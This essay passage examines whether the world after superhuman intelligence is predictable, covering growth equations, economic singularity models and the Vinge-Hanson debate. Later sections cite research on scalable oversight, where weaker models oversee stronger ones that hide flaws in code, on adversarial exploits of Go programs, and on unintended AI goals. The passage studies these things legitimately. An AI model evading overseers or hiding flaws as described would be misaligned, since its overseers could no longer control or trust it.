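Of the three, a *Cauchy horizon* comes closest to claim B. The equations for a rotating black hole allow such a surface deep inside it. Beyond the surface, the laws and the complete earlier state of the world no longer determine what happens, so even Laplace's perfect intelligence could not predict it. Physicists don't know whether real black holes contain such a region. Light falling in builds up near the surface with enormous energy, and Roger Penrose conjectured that effects like this destroy the region, which would preserve determinism. In 2017 Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved that the strongest version of his conjecture is false, but weaker versions may still be true.

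Two simple equations show how these failures differ. The equation dN/dt = kN² has exactly one solution from any positive starting value, and that solution stops at T. The equation dN/dt = 2√N, starting from zero, never reaches infinity at any date, but it has many solutions. N can stay at zero forever, or it can stay there until any moment c and then grow as (t − c)². The equation and the starting value don't determine which happens. The infinity in the doomsday equation therefore doesn't support the idea that the future is open. Arguing for that idea from a growth equation would require one of the second kind, along with evidence that the world obeys it.

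### Economic models of explosive growth

Economists have built similar equations for technology and output. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, inventions raised output, and higher output fed more people. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to its size until recently, as the doomsday equation requires. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This comparison supports the mechanism without relying on a curve fitted to world totals.

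When richer people began to have fewer children, higher output no longer produced more inventors, and the loop broke. Alexander (2019) argues that this cancelled the singularity, and that artificial intelligence might bring it back by letting people turn money directly into researchers, without anyone having more children.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two kinds of singularity. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit but output is always finite. In a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

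Type I can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace. Suppose people reinvest a fixed share of output in more machines, which makes the economy grow by 5% a year at first. If better technology doubles what each machine produces every 35 years, the economy grows by 10% a year after 35 years, 20% after 70 and 40% after 105. Output soon becomes extremely large, but it remains finite at every date.

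Type II can happen if machines also do the research. Write A for the level of technology, and suppose the amount of research rises in step with it. A simple version of the model is then

dA/dt = cA^(1+φ).

Here φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder. A positive φ gives a singularity, while a negative one gives slower-than-exponential growth.

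The evidence on φ suggests that the simple equation would not reach infinity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. But the simple equation leaves out investment. If a fully automated economy used its growing output to build more research machines, a model that included this investment could reach infinity even with a negative φ. So the same evidence can fit either slowing or explosive growth, depending on how much of the economy the machines can run.

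Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If machines do nine tenths of a job instantly but cannot speed up the rest, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Aghion and his co-authors stress that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, however quickly everything else advances.

William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth takes off only if computers and information can easily replace other inputs to production. If they can, productivity growth should be speeding up, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should be climbing towards 100%. He found that productivity growth was not speeding up and that capital's share in the United States had risen, but slowly, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests can detect a change only once it has reached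 the economic statistics, and his data predate the recent spread of artificial intelligence, so his results are weaker evidence about the years since then than about the years he studied.

### A wrong infinity can still be evidence

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable. He did not think output would literally become infinite, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than his equation implied.

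His position is reasonable, because an equation can give an impossible value on one date and accurate values before it. A coin spinning on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles. In 2000 the mathematician Keith Moffatt described this with an equation in which the rate becomes infinite when the coin stops. The real rate never becomes infinite, and the equation stops being accurate a fraction of a second before the end. But the rattle does speed up, and the coin stops at about the time the equation gives an infinite rate.

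For a while, the doomsday equation predicted world population better than an exponential forecast, which looks more cautious because it does not become infinite on any date. World population grew by about 0.8% a year between 1900 and 1950, from 1.65 billion to about 2.5 billion. Extending that rate from 3.0 billion in 1960 gives only 3.9 billion people in 1990. The actual number was about 5.3 billion, and the doomsday equation gave 5.0 billion. By 2020 the exponential forecast was closer, at about 37% too low, while the doomsday equation gave more than three times the real population.

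Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show smooth acceleration over thousands of years. Growth may instead have been fairly steady for long periods and then jumped, first with farming and later with industry. If so, a curve fitted to all the data would suggest continuous acceleration where there had been a few separate jumps, and it would give little idea of when the next might come.

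If the acceleration in the data is real, a singularity at T still lets us forecast that the acceleration will stop before T. It might stop early and quietly, as it did for population, or only after the quantity has become many times larger. We cannot tell which from the equation, because it has no term for whatever will end the growth. In 1960 a forecaster could have learned more about what would end the growth from birth and death rates than from any number of extra points on the population curve.

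## Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is unknowable

Vinge thought the future would become unknowable because minds greater than ours would be driving progress. His claim doesn't depend on a growth curve reaching infinity. Over fifteen years, he used words that fit both claim A, that our models fail, and claim B, that no possible forecaster could succeed.

The comparison with a singularity predates Vinge. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. By Ulam's account, this progress seemed to von Neumann to be heading toward an "essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarks that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress rather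 than superhuman minds.

Von Neumann's remark, at least in Ulam's paraphrase, is about how much life would change, and a person can predict that life will change completely. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. For complex z, the function takes every value except zero arbitrarily close to that point, yet we can calculate its value everywhere else, on either side. We can't tell from a paraphrase whether von Neumann meant the term technically, but if he did, it doesn't imply that what lies beyond the point is unknowable.

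Vinge presented his 1993 essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The first half of that phrase almost repeats claim A. The second half is about the world, but a new reality could still follow rules that somebody could learn.

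His other famous phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", describes what science fiction writers felt when they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do. Vinge wrote that their most careful extrapolations now ended in "the unknowable". They could once place such developments millions of years in the future, but now expected them soon. The wall was therefore a limit on what a group of forecasters could foresee. It had also moved closer, which suggests that it had always been there, much further off.

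In the same essay, Vinge made several forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence. He argued that people could not confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did, and that competition would favour machines without strict built-in rules. He expected a world run by greater minds to still have plenty of uses for machines of about human ability. When he asked what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to", and gave the rise of humankind as his example. But someone who reasons from an analogy is still using a model, even if it is a weak one.

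### What his critics took him to mean

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's version of the singularity because, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, earlier conversations about the singularity had ranged too widely to test any part of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join in on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight contributors' comments under the same title.

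The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea into three claims that could be true separately. *Verticality* is the claim that technology will at some point advance extremely fast, *Superintelligence* that people will create minds far greater than their own, and *Unpredictability* that nobody can foresee what follows. He pointed out that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that we know little about the later world and also "that such knowledge cannot be had". The second part is the step from a model of the future breaking down to the future itself being unpredictable. Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability was true even if the other two claims were, and worried that believing it would discourage people from trying to influence what happens.

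As a counterexample, he forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He may be wrong, but he had reasons, and anyone who says that nothing can be known about that world has to show that his reasons are worthless.

Bostrom had already objected to building unpredictability into the definition of the singularity. When another participant in an online discussion defined it as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, Bostrom (1997) replied in *Re: Black Goo* that this would make it "observer-moment relative". If he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if machines went on to transform the world exactly as everyone expected. He suggested calling that point "the horizon" instead. By the same definition, the return of a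 comet lay beyond a singularity for everyone in 1456, but not for Halley, who was later able to predict it.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, independently chose almost the same term, "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and moves as the observer does. He thought most people could already no longer follow what was happening, since they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing and had never tried to make one. His remark fits the weaker rows of the earlier table, where nobody has predicted an event or the models in use cannot predict it.

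Anders Sandberg, whom the writer Damien Broderick quoted in his comment, also distinguished three singularities. In the first, people become something completely different and unknowable. The second is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The third is a prediction horizon, a date after which the world is too strange for us to predict or understand much of it. Sandberg considered the first the most dangerous, because people use it to end discussions. They say nobody can predict anything about that world, much as a believer might say "It is the Will of God".

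The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that to predict something we need only have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could give him a very high probability of winning. The future would be unknowable in Nielsen's sense only if we couldn't say that any outcome was more likely than another.

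Nielsen thought physics already lets us say more than that. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is right, even a superhuman engineer could not build such a device. We can therefore learn some things future machines cannot do without knowing how to build those machines. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about.

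His definition has its own difficulty, the same one that misled d'Alembert. Suppose Grace says she knows nothing about the world after superhuman intelligence, and so gives every future the same probability. If her list is "people survive" and "people die out", survival gets 50%. If she divides survival into three cases, in which people are in charge, live as dependants or live apart, it gets 75%. If she knows nothing, she has no reason to choose one list over the other. So it is unclear what probabilities someone who knew nothing should give, but Nielsen is right that any reason to favour one future over another is knowledge.

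Hanson argued that people can reason about minds more capable than their own. He saw "no sharp horizon", only a view that fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If he is right, a forecaster's scores would fall steadily towards the baseline the further ahead she looked, as the resident's did for rain. If there were a wall past which the future is unknowable, as Vinge claimed, her scores would be well above the baseline up to some date and no better than it afterwards. Hanson begged Vinge to give up the idea of a wall because he thought the word "unknowable" had stopped many able people from thinking past a certain point.

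### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge noted that people had usually told him machines would never equal human minds, whereas most of these critics accepted that they might and objected to "unknowable". He fell back on what he called a mild form of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also said he had chosen the word "singularity" partly for its use in mathematical modelling, where it marks a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". This is claim A, along with a remedy, which is to replace the failed model with a more complicated description.

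But Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported the strong form of the claim, though he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He also found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. It might have extraordinarily good intuitions, supplied by a vast amount of processing it was unaware of. He thought such a creature was fairly easy to imagine.

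In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that progress would then be less understandable. Hanson complained in response, in a post collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because big changes can still be easy to understand, but Hanson was right that Vinge had left very little to test.

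Yudkowsky, who also took part in the debate, posted a parody of it in the style of the King James Bible. In one verse, his Vinge calls the singularity "self-referential, and thus unknowable" and says that it "causes our models to break down". The verse combines claim A with something like claim B, as Vinge himself later did.

In slides for a talk to computer specialists, Vinge (2005) gave two reasons for the name "singularity". By analogy with mathematics, it marks "a place where the rules profoundly change". By analogy with physics, what comes after it is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances in technology. "Intrinsically" suggests claim B, because it places the difficulty in the future itself. But "less" makes unpredictability a matter of degree, whereas under claim B every forecaster fails. Later in the slides, he said that plenty of unpleasant jobs would very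 likely remain for creatures of about human intelligence. It is hard to see how he could think this if the world after the singularity were unknowable.

Vinge later used stronger wording. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He explained this by comparing humans with other animals, as he had for years. A goldfish, he said, could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

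The comparison is about understanding, which is different from prediction. A goldfish fed every morning can learn to be at the surface at the right time without knowing what a person is. The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point about insects in 1998. He doubted that insects understand anything, but thought their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, and it is right to avoid people, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Finney concluded that we might predict some of what greater minds do without coming close to understanding their thoughts. If so, Vinge could be right that the later world will be much harder to understand, but wrong that nobody can predict anything about it now.

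In these texts, Vinge argues that we should expect very large and strange changes, which would probably break many of our models. He supports the stronger view, that nobody could make better predictions, with analogies and an intuition, and he is frank about this.

### A limit on human forecasters

Yudkowsky (2007) stated the strong form of the claim most clearly, though he didn't hold it. He complained that people were mixing up three schools of thought about the singularity, so he separated them and gave each a *core claim* and a *strong claim*.

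| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology builds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than human will make the future different in kind from anything before it | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable |
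| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | This quickly produces minds vastly greater than ours, before any physical limit stops it |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends the steady improvement of computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, is forecasting a period that the event horizon school calls unpredictable. The strong claim of the intelligence explosion conflicts with that school too, because it is also a forecast of what greater minds will do. Someone who predicts that machines will rapidly improve themselves can't consistently conclude that nobody can know anything about what comes next, since that improvement is part of what comes next.

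As Yudkowsky states it, the event horizon school's argument for its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a greater mind will do without being at least as intelligent, just as only a player as good as a chess computer could predict its next move. Even if this is true of everything a greater mind does, it doesn't follow that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", because an equally intelligent forecaster might still predict it. The argument gives no reason to think such a forecaster is physically impossible, and it assumes that minds this intelligent can exist.

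A defender might answer that no such forecaster could be here in time, because if a superhuman mind were on Earth to make the prediction, superhuman intelligence would already have arrived. This argument resembles MacIntyre's story about the wheel and has the same limit, since neither applies to a forecaster who already has the missing concept or intelligence. A capable enough mind elsewhere, with enough information about Earth, could make the forecast before superhuman intelligence arrived here.

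So the strong claim belongs in the fourth row of the earlier table, with the events that no human institution could predict, one row short of claim B. This may make little difference to a government, which has only human institutions to ask, but it greatly affects what we can infer about the future itself. If the strong claim is true, people are not clever enough to predict that future, but we still don't know whether a clever enough forecaster would find any of it hard to predict.

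### Weather and markets

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, whom Hanson invited to comment in 1998, did not do so, but he later objected to the definition itself in a blog post. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events. He asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future, and pointed out that hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read.

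Szabo is right that unpredictability alone doesn't distinguish the arrival of superhuman intelligence from other events. But his examples are unpredictable only in some respects. Suppose a share price typically moves by 4% in a month, and each month's move is independent of the others. Nobody can say whether the price will be higher in a year, but the typical move over twelve months will be 4% × √12, or about 14%. An investor can use that figure to decide how much to risk, and climate forecasts are useful in the same way.

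A defender of the event horizon could therefore reply that superhuman intelligence would make even averages and typical ranges unpredictable, not only the details. After a crash, an investor still knows roughly how markets behave, but after superhuman intelligence arrives there might be no markets, investors or anything like a price. This reply would make the singularity special, as Szabo asked. But it is a far bolder claim than saying we can't predict the details, and it has known exceptions, such as the limit on copying quantum states.

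Szabo's objection also doesn't show that the world after superhuman intelligence is predictable. If the spread of reading was as hard to foresee as he suggests, forecasters have often failed to predict large changes and may well fail to predict this one.

### A horizon that comes closer

On a third reading of the event horizon, forecasters can see ahead through a certain amount of change, so they see less far ahead in time when change speeds up. This happens without any loss of skill, and the horizon is not a fixed limit.

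Suppose Grace can forecast the world fairly well, but only until the economy has doubled twice. If the economy doubles every 20 years, she can forecast 40 years ahead. If it starts to double every year, she can forecast only two years ahead, even though she is as good at forecasting as before. If she can forecast through n doublings and each takes D years, her horizon is nD years. The horizon for a chaotic system shortens in the same way when errors double faster.

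If growth keeps accelerating, a forecaster's limited foresight can look like a barrier at a fixed date. In the doomsday equation, each doubling uses up half the time that remains before the date T, so two doublings use up three quarters of it. Grace, who can see two doublings ahead, can therefore see 75 years ahead when 100 years remain, 15 when 20 remain, and three when four remain. A better forecaster who could see through ten doublings would see 99.9% of the way to T, but never past it. Both might conclude that something about T makes the future unknowable there.

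They would be mistaken, because no real quantity can follow that equation all the way to T. Suppose growth stops accelerating once the economy doubles every year. Grace's horizon then stays two years ahead of her, so she can eventually see past T. The apparent limit at T came from assuming that the acceleration would continue.

This reading fits some of what Vinge wrote. In 1993 he expected that developments people had thought might take "a million years" would probably happen within the next century. In 1998 Hanson wrote that most people would admit that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to imagine, and that Vinge's radical claim was that the same transformation could happen within a few years. On that description, Vinge and his critics largely agreed about how much change would make the future hard to imagine, but disagreed about how long that change would take.

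Vinge expected such speed because each new kind of mind has tried out ideas faster than the last. Evolution tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can test it in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster again. Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster over the previous century while growth had hardly changed. So it is uncertain whether Grace's horizon will shrink to a couple of years. It is also only an assumption that forecasting across a doubling is always equally hard. Later doublings may bring stranger changes, or forecasters may get better tools.

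The shrinking horizon matters most to people who still think and work at their old speed. A parliament that needs five years to pass a law has plenty of time to act on a warning 40 years ahead, but not on one two years ahead. If the lawmakers also thought and worked 20 times faster, two years would be as useful to them as 40 had been.

When Vinge used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec objected only to the word. He said that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Michael Lorrey, a contributor to a 1998 discussion of the singularity, concluded that it would always be in the future, because people who became more intelligent would also see further.

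Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, and in 2008 he said that his point about unintelligibility might be "moot" if we become smarter on the way. But he wasn't sure that such a person would still be the same person. An embryo grows into a child by small steps, yet Vinge thought the change was too great to call the child an enhanced embryo, and that the change from human to superhuman might be too great to call enhancement as well. If he is right, some later mind may find the transition easy to follow, but that will not help anyone who has to forecast it now.

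Two recent uses of these images are much closer to the third reading than to claim B. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He seems to have meant that there was no turning back, because he went on to forecast what machines would do in 2026 and 2027 and what life might be like in the 2030s. He also wrote that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve, which is close to what Moravec had told Vinge.

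Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has often compared forecasting artificial intelligence to driving in fog. Fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light over each equal length of road. If it removes half every 50 metres, a quarter gets through 100 metres, but less than half of one per cent gets through 400. A driver can therefore see nearby things well and distant things hardly at all. As in claim A, the limit is on what she can see from where she is, and the road ahead may be ordinary. If she can see 100 metres, she has ten seconds to react at 36 kilometres an hour and two and a half at 144.

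## Predicting an agent smarter than the forecaster

Fog limits how far a driver can see, whatever lies on the road. The *event horizon thesis*, that people cannot predict what follows superhuman intelligence, rests on a different reason for failure: minds greater than ours will be choosing what happens. The main argument for it, of which LessWrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives a short version, has four steps:

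1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player.
2. We cannot play as well.
3. So we cannot predict every move.
4. So we cannot predict what follows.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who can't predict every move may still predict many of them, and may also predict where they all lead.

### Certain results from uncertain moves

Chess ratings show how much easier it can be to predict a result than the moves that produce it. If a player's rating is d points above her opponent's, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

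1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. At 800 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99.

Suppose Helen plays chess against Ivan, whose Elo rating is 800 points above hers. On each turn she can narrow his move down to four equally likely candidates. Her chance of predicting all his moves in a 40-move game is 1 in 4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Yet she can expect him to score about 99 points in every 100 games.

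Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks how believing that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, changes what someone expects to see. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. For either man, he would predict whichever move looked best to himself, so his predictions would be identical. The belief changes only how he expects the game to end, because he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. A vast number of positions fit that description, but a draw or a loss would still be evidence against the belief.

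Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they started from somewhere else. His forecast of the destination doesn't depend on predicting the route. An astronomer, by contrast, usually predicts where a planet will be by calculating its path step by step, so a mistake partway through makes the final prediction wrong.

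Small differences grow in a chaotic system, but a driver with a destination makes them shrink. If he misses a turning, he takes the next one, and ten minutes later the mistake no longer matters.

Some readers of the essay thought there was nothing special about this. One wrote that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. A commenter on *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a 2012 repost, made the same point about coins, which have no intelligence even though the share of heads in many tosses will be close to half. Both are right that a result can be more predictable than the steps leading to it without anyone aiming at it. But the friend will find another route if the police close a road, whereas the pinball will just stop somewhere else if someone covers the hole. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) draws the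 same contrast with a nuclear reactor, where the uranium bricks don't push out a control rod that someone has inserted, while a capable agent may well work around an obstacle.

In another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that chooses each chess move at random, using the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's possible moves. If those probabilities are well calibrated, he is equally uncertain about the machine's moves and Kasparov's. But the machine would lose to Kasparov, because it sometimes plays a bad move that Yudkowsky had merely failed to rule out. So to forecast Kasparov's game, you need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each move. A reader pointed out that for the pinball, the probabilities of each bounce are enough to forecast where the ball ends up.

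LessWrong uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the state of mind in which, as a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not have said where it would move, but they knew that it would try to win. The term honours Vinge, but LessWrong's explanation of it rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. Yudkowsky had changed his position by then. In September 1998 he still listed "unknowability" as a feature of his own idea of the singularity.

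### What the forecaster has to know

To make this kind of forecast, the forecaster must know what the agent is trying to do and have reason to think it can succeed. The passenger, for example, has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

Suppose Helen thinks there is one chance in ten that Ivan has decided to lose on purpose. Her forecast of his score falls from 0.99 to about 0.89, and nearly all of her remaining uncertainty is about what he wants. If Ivan were no better than Helen, she would be unsure of the result even knowing that he wanted to win. So as an agent becomes more capable, more of a forecaster's uncertainty is about what the agent's goal is rather than whether it will succeed.

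A forecaster can also easily get an agent's goal wrong, because many goals fit the same past behaviour. If Ivan has won every game at his club, he may care about winning or about impressing the club's president. The two goals lead to the same moves until he plays the president. A forecaster who uses "goal" only as a summary of what an agent has done can't infer from it what the agent will do in a new situation. She needs other evidence, such as how the agent was built or trained.

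A long record of success can mislead in the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Anyone relying on KataGo's record would have been nearly certain that KataGo would win.

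People seem to misjudge language models in a similar way. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether they expected it to get another one right. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers led people to trust the models on too many other questions.

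How much an advantage in ability helps also depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another looks for it. They fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability, measured with chess-style ratings. From the curves they calculated how often an overseer could control a system 400 points stronger, with help from models of intermediate strength. The rates were 51.7% for a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for a war game. Forecasting these success rates doesn't require predicting individual moves, but it does require knowing which game the models are playing.

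Even a correct forecast of the result may leave out what people most want to know. Helen cares only about who wins, and a chess game has no side effects. But the friend could reach the airport on time by driving through red lights and across somebody's garden, and "we will arrive" would still be a correct forecast. The rules of chess also determine every legal move, so even the weakest player can give each one a probability. In the wider world, an agent may do something the forecaster never thought of. This seems to be the best reason to think that superhuman machines would surprise us in ways that chess programs don't.

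### A proof that we cannot predict everything

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the argument from smarter agents into a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its goals. He supposes that a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. Popper argued similarly that nobody can foresee a discovery in full without already having made it.

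If the proof works, it shows that a person will fail to predict at least one decision. She might still predict 99 out of 100, or all the ones that matter to her. The proof also doesn't apply to outcomes. Yampolskiy observes that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess and Go, could not predict each move their program would make, but could predict that it would try to win. His proof therefore supports the third step of the argument for the event horizon but not the fourth.

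Someone who could predict every move Deep Blue made could play chess as well as it did only if she could make each prediction in time. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person examining one position a second without a break would need more than 1,100 years to predict one move. A contributor to the Extropians' mailing list argued in 1998 that people can carry out any computation a machine can, "unless we run out of memory", and so should be able to understand any mind that runs on a computer. Memory is a severe limit, though, and even a person who could follow every step in principle would be too slow to predict a move during the game.

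If the program is deterministic, the forecaster can predict every move without knowing the rules of chess by running a copy on a second computer from the same starting state. A defender of the proof can reply that she and her computer together do play as well as Deep Blue. That is true, but then the proof applies only to people without equally capable machines.

How much an agent surprises a forecaster depends on more than the gap in intelligence between them, although Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to that gap. Two superintelligences playing noughts and crosses would draw every game, and a child can learn to foresee that. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a machine less capable than us overall can still baffle us if it looks for solutions where people don't. The same machine may also be unpredictable in one setting and predictable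 in another. In Arbital's example, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

The people who build such a system are in the same position as the novice, but with more at stake. According to *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who approves the design of an agent more capable than herself must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. She can only have reasons to expect that its actions will serve a certain goal.

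### When nobody knows the goal

Some forecasts don't require knowing an agent's goal, because they are about what no agent can do. Nielsen's example of quantum copying is one, and he gave another from the theory of computation, called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that the time this takes on an ordinary computer grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen said that this had been proved for quantum computers too. It seems likely to be true of them, but mathematicians have not proved it.

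Speed helps less when the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with its size. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. A machine a million times faster than ours can solve problems larger by only about 20 in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If our machine can solve problems of size 60, the faster one can solve problems of size about 80.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the example of the weather to argue that chaos limits greater minds too. The group infers that at some skills, a superintelligence could not be much better than people already are. We can predict with some confidence that no machine will accurately forecast the noon temperature in Paris on a given day five years ahead. But an agent may get around the limit by changing the problem. If it can't forecast whether it will rain on a harvest,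 for example, it might put a roof over the field.

Forecasters can also predict the total effect of many events without predicting each one. When Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, he calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, though nobody could have predicted where any one neutron would go. According to Yudkowsky, the reaction then kept growing as Fermi had predicted, doubling every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can do an equally exact calculation for machines that improve themselves, because nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium. But he hopes to answer a rougher question, whether each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement, making progress accelerate, or to less than one, making it die out.

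We can also use competition to forecast without knowing what any particular agent wants. Finney (1998) thought that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be a simple conclusion that people could draw about greater minds, much as insects learn to avoid us. Suppose two groups of machines start with equal resources. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on something it enjoys and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first group will have 99% of the resources. We can therefore predict that most resources will belong to agents that behave as if they wanted to grow, whatever else they care about.

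The calculation assumes that there are many competitors, that each group keeps its habits, that growth doesn't run out of room and that nobody stops the contest. Bostrom agreed in 1998 that competition would make some of the behaviour of independent agents predictable from economics, but he suspected there might be only one dominant agent, and an agent without rivals can spend its resources as it likes.

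For that case Bostrom proposed the *track hypothesis*. A superintelligence could make the world fit its values, so each plausible set of values leads to a different end state. Once events are on one of these tracks, they follow it to the end. Forecasters could list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence, and each set of values would give a forecast. This reduces an apparently limitless range of futures to a fairly small number.

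Bostrom admitted two difficulties. It may be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value, and even if we could, we might not be able to imagine what living in that world would be like. A third difficulty now looks more serious. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless somebody made a bad mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of tracks has to include unintended goals, such as his example of filling the universe with park benches, and it may become too long to be useful.

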